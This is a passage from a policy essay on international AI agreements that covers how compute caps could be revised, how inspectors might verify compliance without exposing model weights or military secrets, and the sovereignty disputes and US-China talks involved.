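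Some of the rules on challenge inspections cannot be changed through the fast procedure. The same division would make sense for AI, since a government might let a technical body change a FLOP threshold but would want a say before foreign inspectors gained new rights to enter its buildings.

### Export-control lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 governments, including the United States and Russia but not China, that coordinate export controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. Any member can propose a change to the common lists of controlled items. Experts negotiate over the proposal during the year, and the members decide by consensus, usually in December. The lists aren't legally binding, so each government then decides whether to change its own regulations.

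An agreement that updates its rules every year may still be too slow for AI, because members can take much longer to put the changes into national law. In December 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports of certain hacking software. The European Union applied the change about a year later. The United States proposed a rule in 2015, shelved it after security companies complained that it would obstruct ordinary defensive work, and renegotiated the wording with the other members in 2017. It issued the rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original decision.

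Consensus also gives every member a veto. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several members have introduced matching controls, for instance on quantum computers, without waiting for Russia to agree. Governments that already trust one another can coordinate export controls this way, but the approach would be of little use for a limit that has to bind the United States and China equally.

### The EU's delegated acts

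The EU already has a fairly quick way to change a compute threshold. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can amend the threshold of 10^25 FLOP through a delegated act, a legal change that EU lawmakers have authorised it to make on their behalf. The law gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the change. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. If neither objects, the change takes effect and no member state can opt out.

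Lawmakers can revoke the power at any time. It lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews itself unless they object.

In December 2026 the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year (r = 3), an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in August 2024 would have taken less than 10^24 by then. That is an argument for lowering the threshold, but ordinary models are also growing past it, which is an argument for raising it. The Commission may have had good reasons to wait, since a quick procedure for changing the threshold doesn't settle whether to raise or lower it.

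The EU could adopt this system because its members already share a parliament and a court, but an agreement between the United States and China would not have these institutions.

### Two governments and a technical body

The draft by Scher and colleagues would give most of the power to its American-Chinese executive council. The council appoints a director-general to run the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once, and can dismiss the director-general at any time. The technical body proposes changes to definitions and thresholds, and either government can veto them. Changes to the purpose of an article or to the governing bodies count as amendments, which take effect as soon as the council agrees unanimously.

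If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the number of chips that anyone may keep outside monitored facilities, or the boundaries of restricted research. This emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. Consensus does protect the cap written in the text, but an unchanged cap weakens over time, so a government that wants looser rules can get them by vetoing each tighter cap. One government can also undo an urgent change made under the emergency power by withholding its approval for 30 days. The SOLAS procedure, which treats silence as acceptance, would work better. An emergency cap could stay in force unless both governments voted to lift it, although they would then need a lot of confidence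 in the director-general.

Every other country would have to follow rules that it had no vote on. The council must send proposed amendments to all parties with an explanation, and the parties can make suggestions, but the council doesn't have to adopt any. Leaving in protest would also be hard, because a departing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable.

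The usual reply is that a state consents to later changes when it joins, as it does under the Montreal Protocol. This argument is decent if the treaty says clearly what may change. It is weaker here because the Montreal Protocol, unlike this draft, gives every party a vote on adjustments. One compromise would be to let two-thirds of the other parties block a change within 30 days. If r is 3, efficiency gains during a month's wait are only about 10 per cent, which seems acceptable in return for giving those parties a say. The treaty could also limit how far the technical body may move a threshold in one year.

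National courts may not enforce later changes to an agreement, even if their country consented to such changes in advance. In 2006 an American appeals court ruled that a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for a pesticide was not law it could enforce. That case did not concern adjustments, but each country in an AI agreement would still need to pass a law giving later changes domestic force.

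### One revision, from evidence to effect

Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the technical body, as the draft allows, tests models trained below it. It finds that a new model trained with a third of that amount performs as well as last year's models trained at the cap.

The technical body first has to check that the result is real. The developer might have trained the model on the test questions, or the model might use far more compute to answer each question. Suppose this check takes two months. Drafting a new cap of 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP takes another month, partly because other numbers have to change with it. Sixteen H100s would take five years to reach the old cap but only about 20 months to reach the new one, so the technical body might propose lowering the exemption to five chips. Suppose the two governments then agree within a month, which is an optimistic estimate.

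Developers need notice of rule changes. A company might be halfway through a lawful training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP when the governments vote to ban runs of that size, and stopping it would waste everything spent so far. The council could let the company finish, or give three months' notice and accept that some companies will rush to start large runs before the deadline.

Lowering the cap also requires changes to monitoring. At the old cap, a 10 per cent error in measuring a month's computation on a cluster of 10,000 H100s could hide one run, but at the new cap a 3.3 per cent error could do so. Inspectors would have to recalibrate their sensors, and owners of between 6 and 16 chips would have to declare them for the first time. Six months for these changes seems reasonable, since the draft gives states 120 days to find and consolidate clusters when the agreement begins. The notice period can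 run at the same time.

The total is ten months. If r is 3, the compute needed for a given ability falls by another factor of 2.5 in that time, which cancels most of the threefold cut before it takes effect.

The table compares this delay with the others. The comparison is rough because some delays run from the proposal and others from the decision.

| Procedure | Delay | Efficiency gain meanwhile if r = 3 | If r = 6 |
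|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change in the draft by Scher and colleagues | None | None | None |
| EU delegated act | 3 to 6 months from the Commission's decision | 1.3 to 1.7 times | 1.6 to 2.4 times |
| The example above | 10 months from the first test | 2.5 times | 4.5 times |
| Chemical weapons annex, without objections | About 12 months from the proposal | 3 times | 6 times |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | About 14 months from the proposal | 3.6 times | 8 times |
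| Chemical weapons annex, Novichok | At least 19 months from the proposal | 5.7 times | 17 times |
| North-East Atlantic emission area | 28 months from the decision | 13 times | 65 times |
| Amendment of the IMO's founding treaty | 9 years from the decision | 20,000 times | 10 million times |

The parties can allow for the delay by setting the cap lower than the evidence alone would suggest. Just before a new cap takes effect, the evidence behind the old one is as old as the interval between revisions plus the delay. The safety margin should therefore be at least

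margin = r^(T + d),

where T is the interval and d is the delay, both in years. With yearly revisions, a ten-month delay and r = 3, the margin is 7.5, so the new cap should be about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10^23. If r is 6, the margin is 27. Developers will dislike this, because for most of the year the cap would be stricter than the evidence strictly required.

This assumes that inspectors can adapt equipment they already have. If a revision needed new functions inside the chips, development and replacement would take at least five and a half years, according to estimates that Ansari cites, so a one-month vote would hardly be better than a six-month one. Monitoring devices should therefore have spare precision and replaceable software from the start. But replaceable software is easier to tamper with, so each party would want to inspect every update.

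Firms can reasonably object to frequent rule changes, because a data centre takes years to pay for itself and a company can't plan well if the centre's permitted use changes every few months. The IMO responds to a similar concern by normally letting SOLAS amendments take effect only once every four years, with exceptions for urgent cases, so that shipowners and shipbuilders can deal with them together. Four years would be too long for AI, because efficiency would grow 81-fold in that time if it tripled each year (r = 3). One change a year on a fixed date, with an emergency procedure for surprises, would be a better compromise.

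Businesses sometimes want the rules changed. According to cash.ch, German shipowners supported the Net-Zero Framework because Europe already has similar rules and they would like their competitors to follow them too. AI developers under strict national laws might support a stricter international limit for the same reason.

### Review dates, formulas, triggers and expiry

Scher and colleagues propose a conference every three years from the start of the agreement, and say the interval may need to be shorter. It would almost certainly need to be shorter if the cap could be changed only at conferences, because at r = 3, three years of progress cut the compute needed by a factor of 27. The draft lets the technical body propose changes between conferences, so the conferences would mainly examine whether the agreement as a whole still works.

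If an agreement sets a date for reviewing its rules, the parties have to meet, but they may still fail to reach a decision. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference every five years and have never amended the treaty. Their conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

An automatic formula would lower the cap without a meeting, for example by dividing it by three each year. Companies would know the limit years ahead, and the cap would keep falling even if governments were deadlocked. But nobody knows the right rate, r, very well. If the formula assumes 3, then after five years the cap will be 32 times too loose if the true value is 6, and 32 times too strict if it is 1.5. A formula therefore works best as the default, with regular votes to correct the rate.

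The parties could instead revise the cap after an event, such as the low-compute test result that Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest. This follows the evidence more closely than a formula does. But a developer that knows about the trigger can keep its best result secret or submit a weaker model for testing, and the statistical signals produce many false alarms. A trigger that forces the council to vote within 30 days would be safer than one that changes the cap automatically, as long as the old cap doesn't stay in place if the council fails to vote.

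Expiry clauses put the most pressure on governments, because the rule disappears unless they renew it. New START had a ten-year term that could be extended once, by up to five years. The United States and Russia extended it in 2021, and it expired in February 2026 without a successor. An AI cap that expired this way could set off a race on a date everyone knew in advance. Expiry is better suited to powers that governments might abuse, such as the power to restrict research, since officials would regularly have to justify keeping them.

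### Making it harder to loosen a rule

Two recent revisions loosened AI rules, although people who support flexible rules usually imagine that governments will use the flexibility to tighten them. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, the first set from August 2026 to December 2027 and the second from August 2027 to August 2028. The postponement became law six days before the first duties would have applied.

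Neither change went through a simplified procedure. A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, and the EU passed an ordinary law. Making a treaty hard to amend therefore offers only limited protection against loosening, because governments that no longer want a rule can usually find a way out of it. Loosening a rule can also be the right decision. The EU had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow, and a treaty body might discover that its cap was blocking harmless medical research.

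An agreement could make tightening easier than loosening. For instance, the technical body could lower a cap unless both governments objected, while raising it would require both governments' agreement and six months of public notice. However, this would make mistakes harder to correct. If the technical body misread a test and cut the cap tenfold, one government could block the correction to hurt the other's companies. Narrow exemptions would reduce the damage. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body approve training above the cap for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, subject to the council's veto.

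### Broad principles and specific rules

A broad principle goes out of date much more slowly than a number. The first article of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues forbids every party to develop superintelligence by any means, and that wording could stay the same for decades. But inspectors can't enforce it directly, because the draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test whether a model meets that definition. Enforcement therefore relies almost entirely on specific numerical limits. Under the draft, anyone who breaks these limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

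Numerical limits also prevent some arguments. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, so any dispute over whether a test had exceeded the limit would be about measurement. If they had banned "unreasonably large" tests instead, they would have argued repeatedly about what was reasonable.

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two approaches. It forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on a list. The lists mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. The 2018 Salisbury attack was therefore already forbidden, and the slow revision of the lists left a gap only in the monitoring.

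An AI agreement could forbid any training meant to produce a model more dangerous than its compute cap was designed to allow, however little compute the training used. A developer who discovered a method that needed much less compute could not lawfully use it to build such a model while governments were still negotiating a new cap. But it would be hard to prove what the developer intended, because almost every AI developer has an innocent reason to want a more capable model, whereas few people have an innocent reason to make a nerve agent. States would probably rely on the rule in flagrant cases and argue about it in all the others, so they would still need to keep the cap up to date.

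The definitions need similar care. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad and should exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers. But they worry that a treaty limited to today's machine learning would encourage researchers to invent something that falls outside it. They expect that if a new kind of AI needed far fewer chips, the agreement would have to change and enforcement might become much harder. Lowering the FLOP cap would help little in that case, and the parties would have to use the slow amendment procedure or negotiate a new treaty.

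## Protecting secrets and security under monitoring

Each time the parties lower a compute cap, inspectors have to look more closely at more clusters, which hold many secrets unrelated to the agreement. A state may believe that revealing enough to prove its compliance makes it less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements. According to Baker and colleagues, preventing leaks that endangered a state's security was crucial in past arms control, and protecting trade secrets was somewhat less important. An AI data centre may hold both kinds of secret on the same chips.

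### What monitoring could expose

A developer's most valuable secret is usually the weights of its best model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that the weights are the end product of the developer's whole investment, so a thief gets the model's abilities without repeating the research. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards and give it to others.

Inspectors would also see training methods, because the draft by Scher and colleagues requires developers to report all code and data for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Under the draft's cap, the models from these runs would at first probably be weaker than DeepSeek-R1, which anybody can download, so a rival would gain little by stealing them. But data centres would still be running older models that were trained with far more compute and would be worth stealing. A looser agreement would also bring inspectors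 close to the newest models.

Customers tell AI models about their illnesses, business plans and legal problems. Training data can be just as private. Scher and colleagues mention health records, bank data and classified material. If an intelligence agency used the data centre, its questions would show what it was investigating, and even a sudden rise in use could reveal that an operation had begun.

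The draft would also require each state to submit a register of its large clusters every 90 days, with their locations, chip types and connections. Scher and colleagues say that concentrated chips are easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could use such information to choose military targets but reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk. This reply is decent for very large data centres, which satellites can find anyway. It is weaker for small sites, and for what inspectors learn about power and cooling, because a data centre is much easier to damage than a missile silo.

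Some technical information needs less protection. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that the leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand the industry's general technical metrics, so publishing them is unlikely to change the balance between the two countries. This argument is about public disclosure, but it suggests that a treaty could require fairly broad reporting of general figures and reserve the expensive protections for weights, code and data.

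The host government mainly fears spying and sabotage. The company fears that competitors, including those in its own country, will get its methods. Its users fear that some government will read their conversations. The rival government, which wants to inspect, fears that the host will use secrecy as an excuse to hide a violation. It also has to protect its test questions during an inspection, because they may contain knowledge about weapons and a developer who saw them could train a model to pass. The United States and China would each be both host and inspector, so each government would have all of these worries.

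### Managed access for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access let a host shield sensitive items as long as it still answers the inspectors' question. The host may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to pick a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all, and it may limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present.

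These rules would work for part of an AI inspection. Inspectors could count chips, check seals and look for hidden rooms while an escort kept them away from the screens. But chemical inspectors can do without the factory's computers, whereas AI inspectors visit a data centre to check its computers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, to which Harack belongs, points out that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. So managed access protects secrets quite well, but it can't show what the chips compute. To find that out, inspectors need either records and code, which may be highly sensitive, or monitoring equipment.

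### Risks from the monitoring equipment

Baker and colleagues warn that a network tap or power sensor could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. A tap is the greater worry because it handles the data itself. Since a tap can't read encrypted traffic without the key, an operator might also have to give up some protection against ordinary thieves to satisfy inspectors.

Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same devices, with simple, public and perhaps jointly developed designs. The host could watch their manufacture, scan them on arrival and take a random sample apart. The sample would probably reveal widespread tampering but usually miss a single altered device, which may be enough to steal a model.

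The host can also limit how much data the devices send out. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. A device limited to a kilobyte a day would need almost three million years to leak that much. At a gigabyte a day it would need less than three years, and ten devices that each sent a different part would need about 100 days, so the host has to limit the total for the whole site. Keeping the devices off the internet also makes it harder for the other side to send a message to all of them at once, which it might want to do for sabotage.

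The gateway device from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would leave fewer devices to vet, because it monitors the data centre's outside link instead of each chip or server.

Publishing the designs lets independent experts find flaws, but it also helps cheats. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that verification research could serve as a guide for evaders. Baker and colleagues suggest having experts vet some details in public while others stay secret. Keeping some details secret is sensible for the choice of tests, but it is harder to justify for a device inside somebody else's data centre, since the host has good reason to reject any part it can't examine.

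A central store of evidence would be another target. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices away from a training site and requires a log of who looked at what. But it lets the technical body request checkpoints of the model, including the finished version, and leaves the details to an annex. If that body kept copies, a single break-in could expose models from every developer in the agreement. It would be safer to leave the checkpoints under seal at the developer's site and give the technical body only their hashes, a few dozen bytes each. If the developer destroyed a checkpoint, the inspectors would know it was missing and could treat this like a refused inspection.

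### Who may switch the chips off

Under the draft, monitoring equipment may include a way for the executive council to disable chips remotely if it can't verify compliance. A government that depended on those chips to run its hospitals, banks or armed forces would give others the means to stop these services. A criminal or a third state that gained control of the mechanism could also disable the chips.

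The usual safeguard is to require approval from several parties. The council acts only by consensus, so the United States could not switch off Chinese chips without China's agreement. But a violator on the council can also block its own punishment. Excluding the accused state from the vote would make the threat credible again, but that state would again have to fear that its rival might use the mechanism dishonestly. Countries outside the council are worse off, since two foreign governments could agree to disable their chips and they would have no vote.

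Baker and colleagues' compromise avoids most of this by having each government license its own chips while the other side watches. But someone could still stop all the other chips by sabotaging the few that approve licences, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping spares in highly secure places. The United States and China seem more likely to accept a system that reports violations and leaves the response to governments than one that can turn off a rival's data centres.

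### Proofs that keep the data private

Confidential computing is one of several ways to run an agreed program on private data and show another party only the result. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the United States and China could use such methods to check compliance with an AI treaty without revealing their secrets. Some Chinese experts are also interested. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data.

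Dong is right in principle, but this is much harder to do for a large model that a hostile government wants to steal. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, chips such as the H100 can already do it on a limited scale for computations that aren't very sensitive. Extremely sensitive computations would require serious investment in data-centre security. *AI Security Priorities* considers protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. Better security would also protect companies from ordinary theft, so they have a reason to pay for some of it even if no treaty follows.

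A trusted cluster is a small group of computers that both sides help to secure, so that neither has to rely on security features in the other's chips. The inspectors' side supplies the computers, guards them against tampering and operates them. The host controls the room, where it watches every cable, supervises the operators and checks what they carry out. It may also enclose the room in metal to block radio signals. The cluster can take in a great deal of information but releases only a short answer. A guard might still take a bribe, though Baker and colleagues point out that companies already accept that risk in their own data centres.

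If the trusted cluster is in the developer's building, the weights never leave the site, but the parties have to secure a cluster at every developer. A single shared facility, which Harack and colleagues propose, is easier to guard. But the weights would have to travel there, and everybody's secrets would pass through one place.

Limiting inspectors to yes-or-no answers protects large files much better than it protects small secrets. Copying a model would take trillions of answers, but the answers to 20 well-chosen questions can single out one possibility in a million. Baker and colleagues suggest that the program should also restrict what the inspectors' tests may do, for example by letting them run the model but not read individual weights.

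If the parties design all the tests in advance, little can leak, but the tests may miss a violation that nobody expected. Human auditors can follow up a suspicious result, but they remember what they have seen and could leak it. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating volunteer auditors as an extreme remedy. AI auditors could also follow up results, and the parties could erase their memories afterwards, but it is unclear when such systems will be reliable enough.

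Some American and Chinese researchers have begun to examine these problems together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and ways to develop the technology so that both countries trust it. It concludes that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both will take more research and testing.

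### Was this model tested before release?

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives an example of a rule that a verification system might check. Under this rule, developers could use only AI systems on an approved list, even inside their own companies, and an AI system might have to pass a standard set of tests to be listed. Amodo gives a similar example, in which the claim to be checked is that certain chips are running a specific model that has passed certain tests. Amodo's approach, which it calls "structured transparency", would withhold the weights, the training and customer data, and the test questions.

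Suppose a developer has finished a model and wants to release it. The check might go as follows.

1. The developer gives the inspectors a hash of the weights and loads an encrypted copy of the model into a trusted cluster in its own building.
2. The inspectors load their encrypted test questions. Both sides have already read the program that will run the tests.
3. The program computes the hash again, which prevents the developer from substituting a tamer model. It then runs the tests.
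4. A short signed message comes out with the hash, the version of the tests, the date and the word "pass" or "fail". The host makes sure that it contains nothing else, and the cluster erases its memory.
5. After the release, chip records or network taps supply a hash of the model that is actually answering customers. If it matches, the answer to the inspectors' question is yes.

| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
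|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the model passed | The test questions |
| Host government | That the test took place, and what the message said | The test questions, and the weights unless its own laws let it demand them |
| Other government | That a model with a certain hash passed on a certain date, and whether customers are using that model | The weights, code, training data, detailed scores and customers' conversations |
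| Users | Whether the model is on the approved list | Nearly everything else |

The message would be about 100 bytes long, roughly a ten-billionth the size of the model, but its hashes would still show how often the developer finishes a model. And if a model fails a test of whether it can help make biological weapons, the other government learns that the developer has a model with that ability. Reporting one overall result for all the tests would reveal less, but then the developer wouldn't know what to fix. The program could give the developer a more detailed report than it gives the inspectors, although this would also make it easier to train a model just to pass the tests.

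The system covers only this model on these chips. It can't show that the tests were good or that the developer has no untested model on a hidden cluster.

### Military data centres

Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that future treaties may have to cover even that work. Governments have three main options for their military data centres: include them, exempt them, or check only their size.

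Including sensitive sites would strengthen the agreement most, because no kind of building would then shelter a forbidden training run from inspectors. But all the safeguards above would have to work against the world's best intelligence services, and they don't yet. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes sensitive sites but would rely more on automated monitoring there and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. For example, an army could put its large AI clusters in a separate building so that inspectors would never have to go near a command centre.

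A military exemption would protect military secrets completely and would probably make an agreement much easier to sign. It would also let a government carry out any forbidden project by moving it to a military base. The agreement could still restrain private companies, which would be useful if the main danger were an accident in a commercial race. But if the two governments mainly fear each other's secret projects, an exemption removes most of the reason for an agreement.

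Checking only the size is a compromise, and its value depends heavily on the cap. At 40 per cent of their top speed, about 80 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in a year. Under the strict cap of 10^24 FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues, a military could therefore have fewer than 80 chips in total if a violation is to take at least a year. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, it could have about 80,000, which is enough for a lot of military work. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year (r = 3), that limit would have to drop to about 3,000 chips after three years to prevent the training of equally capable models.

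Inspectors could check a data centre's size from outside. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors weighed and scanned vehicles leaving former missile plants but could not enter the plants. At a data centre, inspectors could scan deliveries for chips and meter the power supply. To avoid revealing periods of heavy military use, the meter could report only whether the daily average had exceeded a limit, such as 80 megawatts. The parties would have to lower that limit as chips became more efficient, because the same power would support more computing.

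### Surveillance and power at home

A government could also use the monitoring against its own people. A list of every large cluster would help it pressure companies it disliked, and remote shutdown would let it turn off their clusters in seconds. Records of what chips compute could include what citizens ask an AI model.

How much the monitoring reveals about ordinary people depends on the rule. To enforce a cap on training, inspectors need to know the size of each training run but don't have to read anyone's conversations. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also suggests banning certain uses, such as fraud and secret influence campaigns. To enforce those bans, a person or program would have to examine what customers were doing, and the government would have a say in what counted as a secret influence campaign. A state worried about monitoring being abused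 domestically should therefore prefer rules on training where they are good enough.

Monitoring only the largest users of chips, as Baker and colleagues propose, is probably the best single protection for private citizens and small companies. But the threshold for monitoring would gradually fall as algorithms improve, and Scher and colleagues already set it at 16 chips to start.

Scher and colleagues defend chip control and monitoring against this worry by arguing, as they do for their limits on research, that superintelligence in the hands of a few people (perhaps one to ten) would be a greater threat. They add that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts nuclear publications. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

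The existing surveillance shows that a government can obtain such powers, but it gives little reassurance about how the government would use them. Narrow legal powers and transparency are better safeguards, but they work only where courts and journalists can hold the government to them.

Control by several countries could stop one government from disabling another's chips, but it would do less to prevent domestic abuse. A foreign inspector in a data centre is there to check the amount of training, and would have neither the means nor much reason to find out whether the host government was reading its citizens' conversations. The host government can't get those conversations from the monitoring equipment if the equipment never collects them, or erases them on site after producing a yes-or-no answer, but it may still be able to demand them from the company.

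## National sovereignty and the positions of governments

A government might refuse to admit inspectors even if they could learn only whether the state had kept the rules. Sovereignty is a state's right to run its own affairs without outside control, and governments invoke it to make at least three complaints about AI agreements: that foreign officials would work on their territory, that outsiders would limit their economic and military policy, and that some states would have more rights than others. Better privacy technology might reduce the need for foreign officials, but it would not remove the limits on policy or the unequal rights.

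### Foreign officials on national territory

Most states have long accepted short-notice inspections under the Additional Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a government is wrong to call AI inspections an unprecedented attack on its sovereignty.

Powerful states have tended to keep more control over inspections than other states. The five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers decide which of their civilian sites the IAEA may inspect, while the other parties must let it inspect all their nuclear material. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention if it might threaten national security, although the convention doesn't allow such refusals.

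Congress could attach the same condition to an AI treaty, and China would probably copy it. Each government could then keep inspectors out of the sites that worried the other most. Inspections would still have some value, because the treaty could count a refusal as evidence of a violation, but many would turn into diplomatic arguments.

### Outside limits on economic and military policy

A compute cap would limit which models a country's companies may build and perhaps what its armed forces may train. The usual reply to this concern is that a state uses its sovereignty when it signs a treaty. An international court took this view in 1923, when Germany argued that its right to stay neutral overrode a clause in the Treaty of Versailles that opened the Kiel Canal to foreign ships. The judges called the right to enter into international engagements "an attribute of State sovereignty". Germany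 had signed the treaty after losing a war, so the case also shows that a state may have very little choice when it gives its legal consent.

Most arms treaties let a party leave after a few months' notice, which makes the loss of freedom easier to accept. The draft by Scher and colleagues is much less reassuring, because a departing state must first give up its large computing clusters.

These legal points won't persuade a government that thinks the limit would help its rival, and both Washington and Beijing seem to think so. Trump said in September that China wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, as saying that Chinese officials naturally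 see any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

Either suspicion could be right, depending on the agreement's terms. If both countries can easily reach the cap with the chips they have, the United States loses much of the benefit of owning more chips. If the agreement also stops both from adding chips, China stays behind in hardware for as long as the agreement lasts. Negotiators might find a combination of limits that both could accept, but they would have to discuss chip numbers, which the two governments have so far kept out of their safety talks.

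This is the hardest of the three complaints to answer. A government that expects a lasting and decisive advantage from being first has little reason to accept limits, or even to tell its rival what it is training, unless it believes the race is dangerous for the winner too.

### Unequal rights between states

China's premier, Li Qiang, warned in July 2025 that AI could become "an exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone* (Cairns, 2025) reports that Li was criticising technological monopolies and restrictions, without naming the United States.

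Unequal treaties can still attract nearly every country. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members, and about 190 states have joined. In return, the other members received help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament. They have complained for decades that the nuclear powers have not kept that promise. India called the treaty discriminatory, never signed it, and developed nuclear weapons.

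A compute cap would affect countries unequally even though the same limit applies to all of them. If the cap stops new training but lets data centres keep running older models that exceed it, countries that already have such models keep them, while the others can never train their own and have to rent from foreigners, who may raise the price or cut off access. Guaranteed access would help, but the guarantee would be only as reliable as the states giving it. Equal rights to build frontier AI would be fairer, but would increase the number of dangerous projects to monitor. The cap's unequal effects are therefore a good reason to give smaller states benefits and votes, but not to let every state train whatever it likes.

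### The 1963 nuclear test ban

In the late 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. They could detect explosions in the air or under water from a distance, but seismometers couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors would have to visit the site to settle doubtful cases.

The American government had once asked for 20 inspections a year. By early 1963 it wanted seven, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Inspections also gave inspectors a chance to spy. That April, Khrushchev complained to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, that he had persuaded his colleagues to offer three because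 he believed Washington would accept it.

The quality of the seismometers mattered more than the gap between three and seven inspections. Suppose the seismometers left 100 tremors a year unexplained and one of them was a secret test. Three random inspections would have had a 3 per cent chance of finding it, and seven a 7 per cent chance. If better instruments had reduced the unexplained tremors to ten, the chances would have been 30 and 70 per cent.

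The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never agreed on how many on-site inspections to allow. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only ones that required inspectors. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout. But it did little to stop the United States and the Soviet Union from developing new weapons, because they went on to carry out well over a thousand tests underground. A ban on all tests, with on-site inspections, opened for signature in 1996 but has still not taken effect.

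An AI agreement could easily end up the same way, limiting what outsiders can see but not the work that only inspectors could check. For example, it might cover the construction of very large data centres but not the training inside them. That would still slow a race somewhat. But a training run may be undetectable from abroad, unlike an underground explosion, which shakes the ground in other countries, so the part left out of an AI agreement could be larger and more important.

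Opponents of the nuclear test ban also used real technical doubts to argue against it. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was, so critics assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty of digging the hole unnoticed. Daley expects the same argument over compute caps and describes how it could escalate. A state that fears spying restricts the inspectors, which leaves more doubt about whether it complies. Opponents in the other country then demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying.

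Negotiators could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on how large a violation inspectors must be able to detect, and with what probability. Joint experiments would also help. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the 1996 treaty's verification system. Daley suggests much shorter rounds of tests for AI, starting unofficially if necessary.

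### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments first held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The talks went badly, partly because the delegations were mismatched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and soon turned to American export controls. That November, however, Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

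Trump's administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed both the US and Chinese governments. Zhu (2026) reports in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue between their governments. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system of warnings about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal.

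The leaders approved the idea in Washington that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. However, the White House says both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese ministry kept writing "AI".

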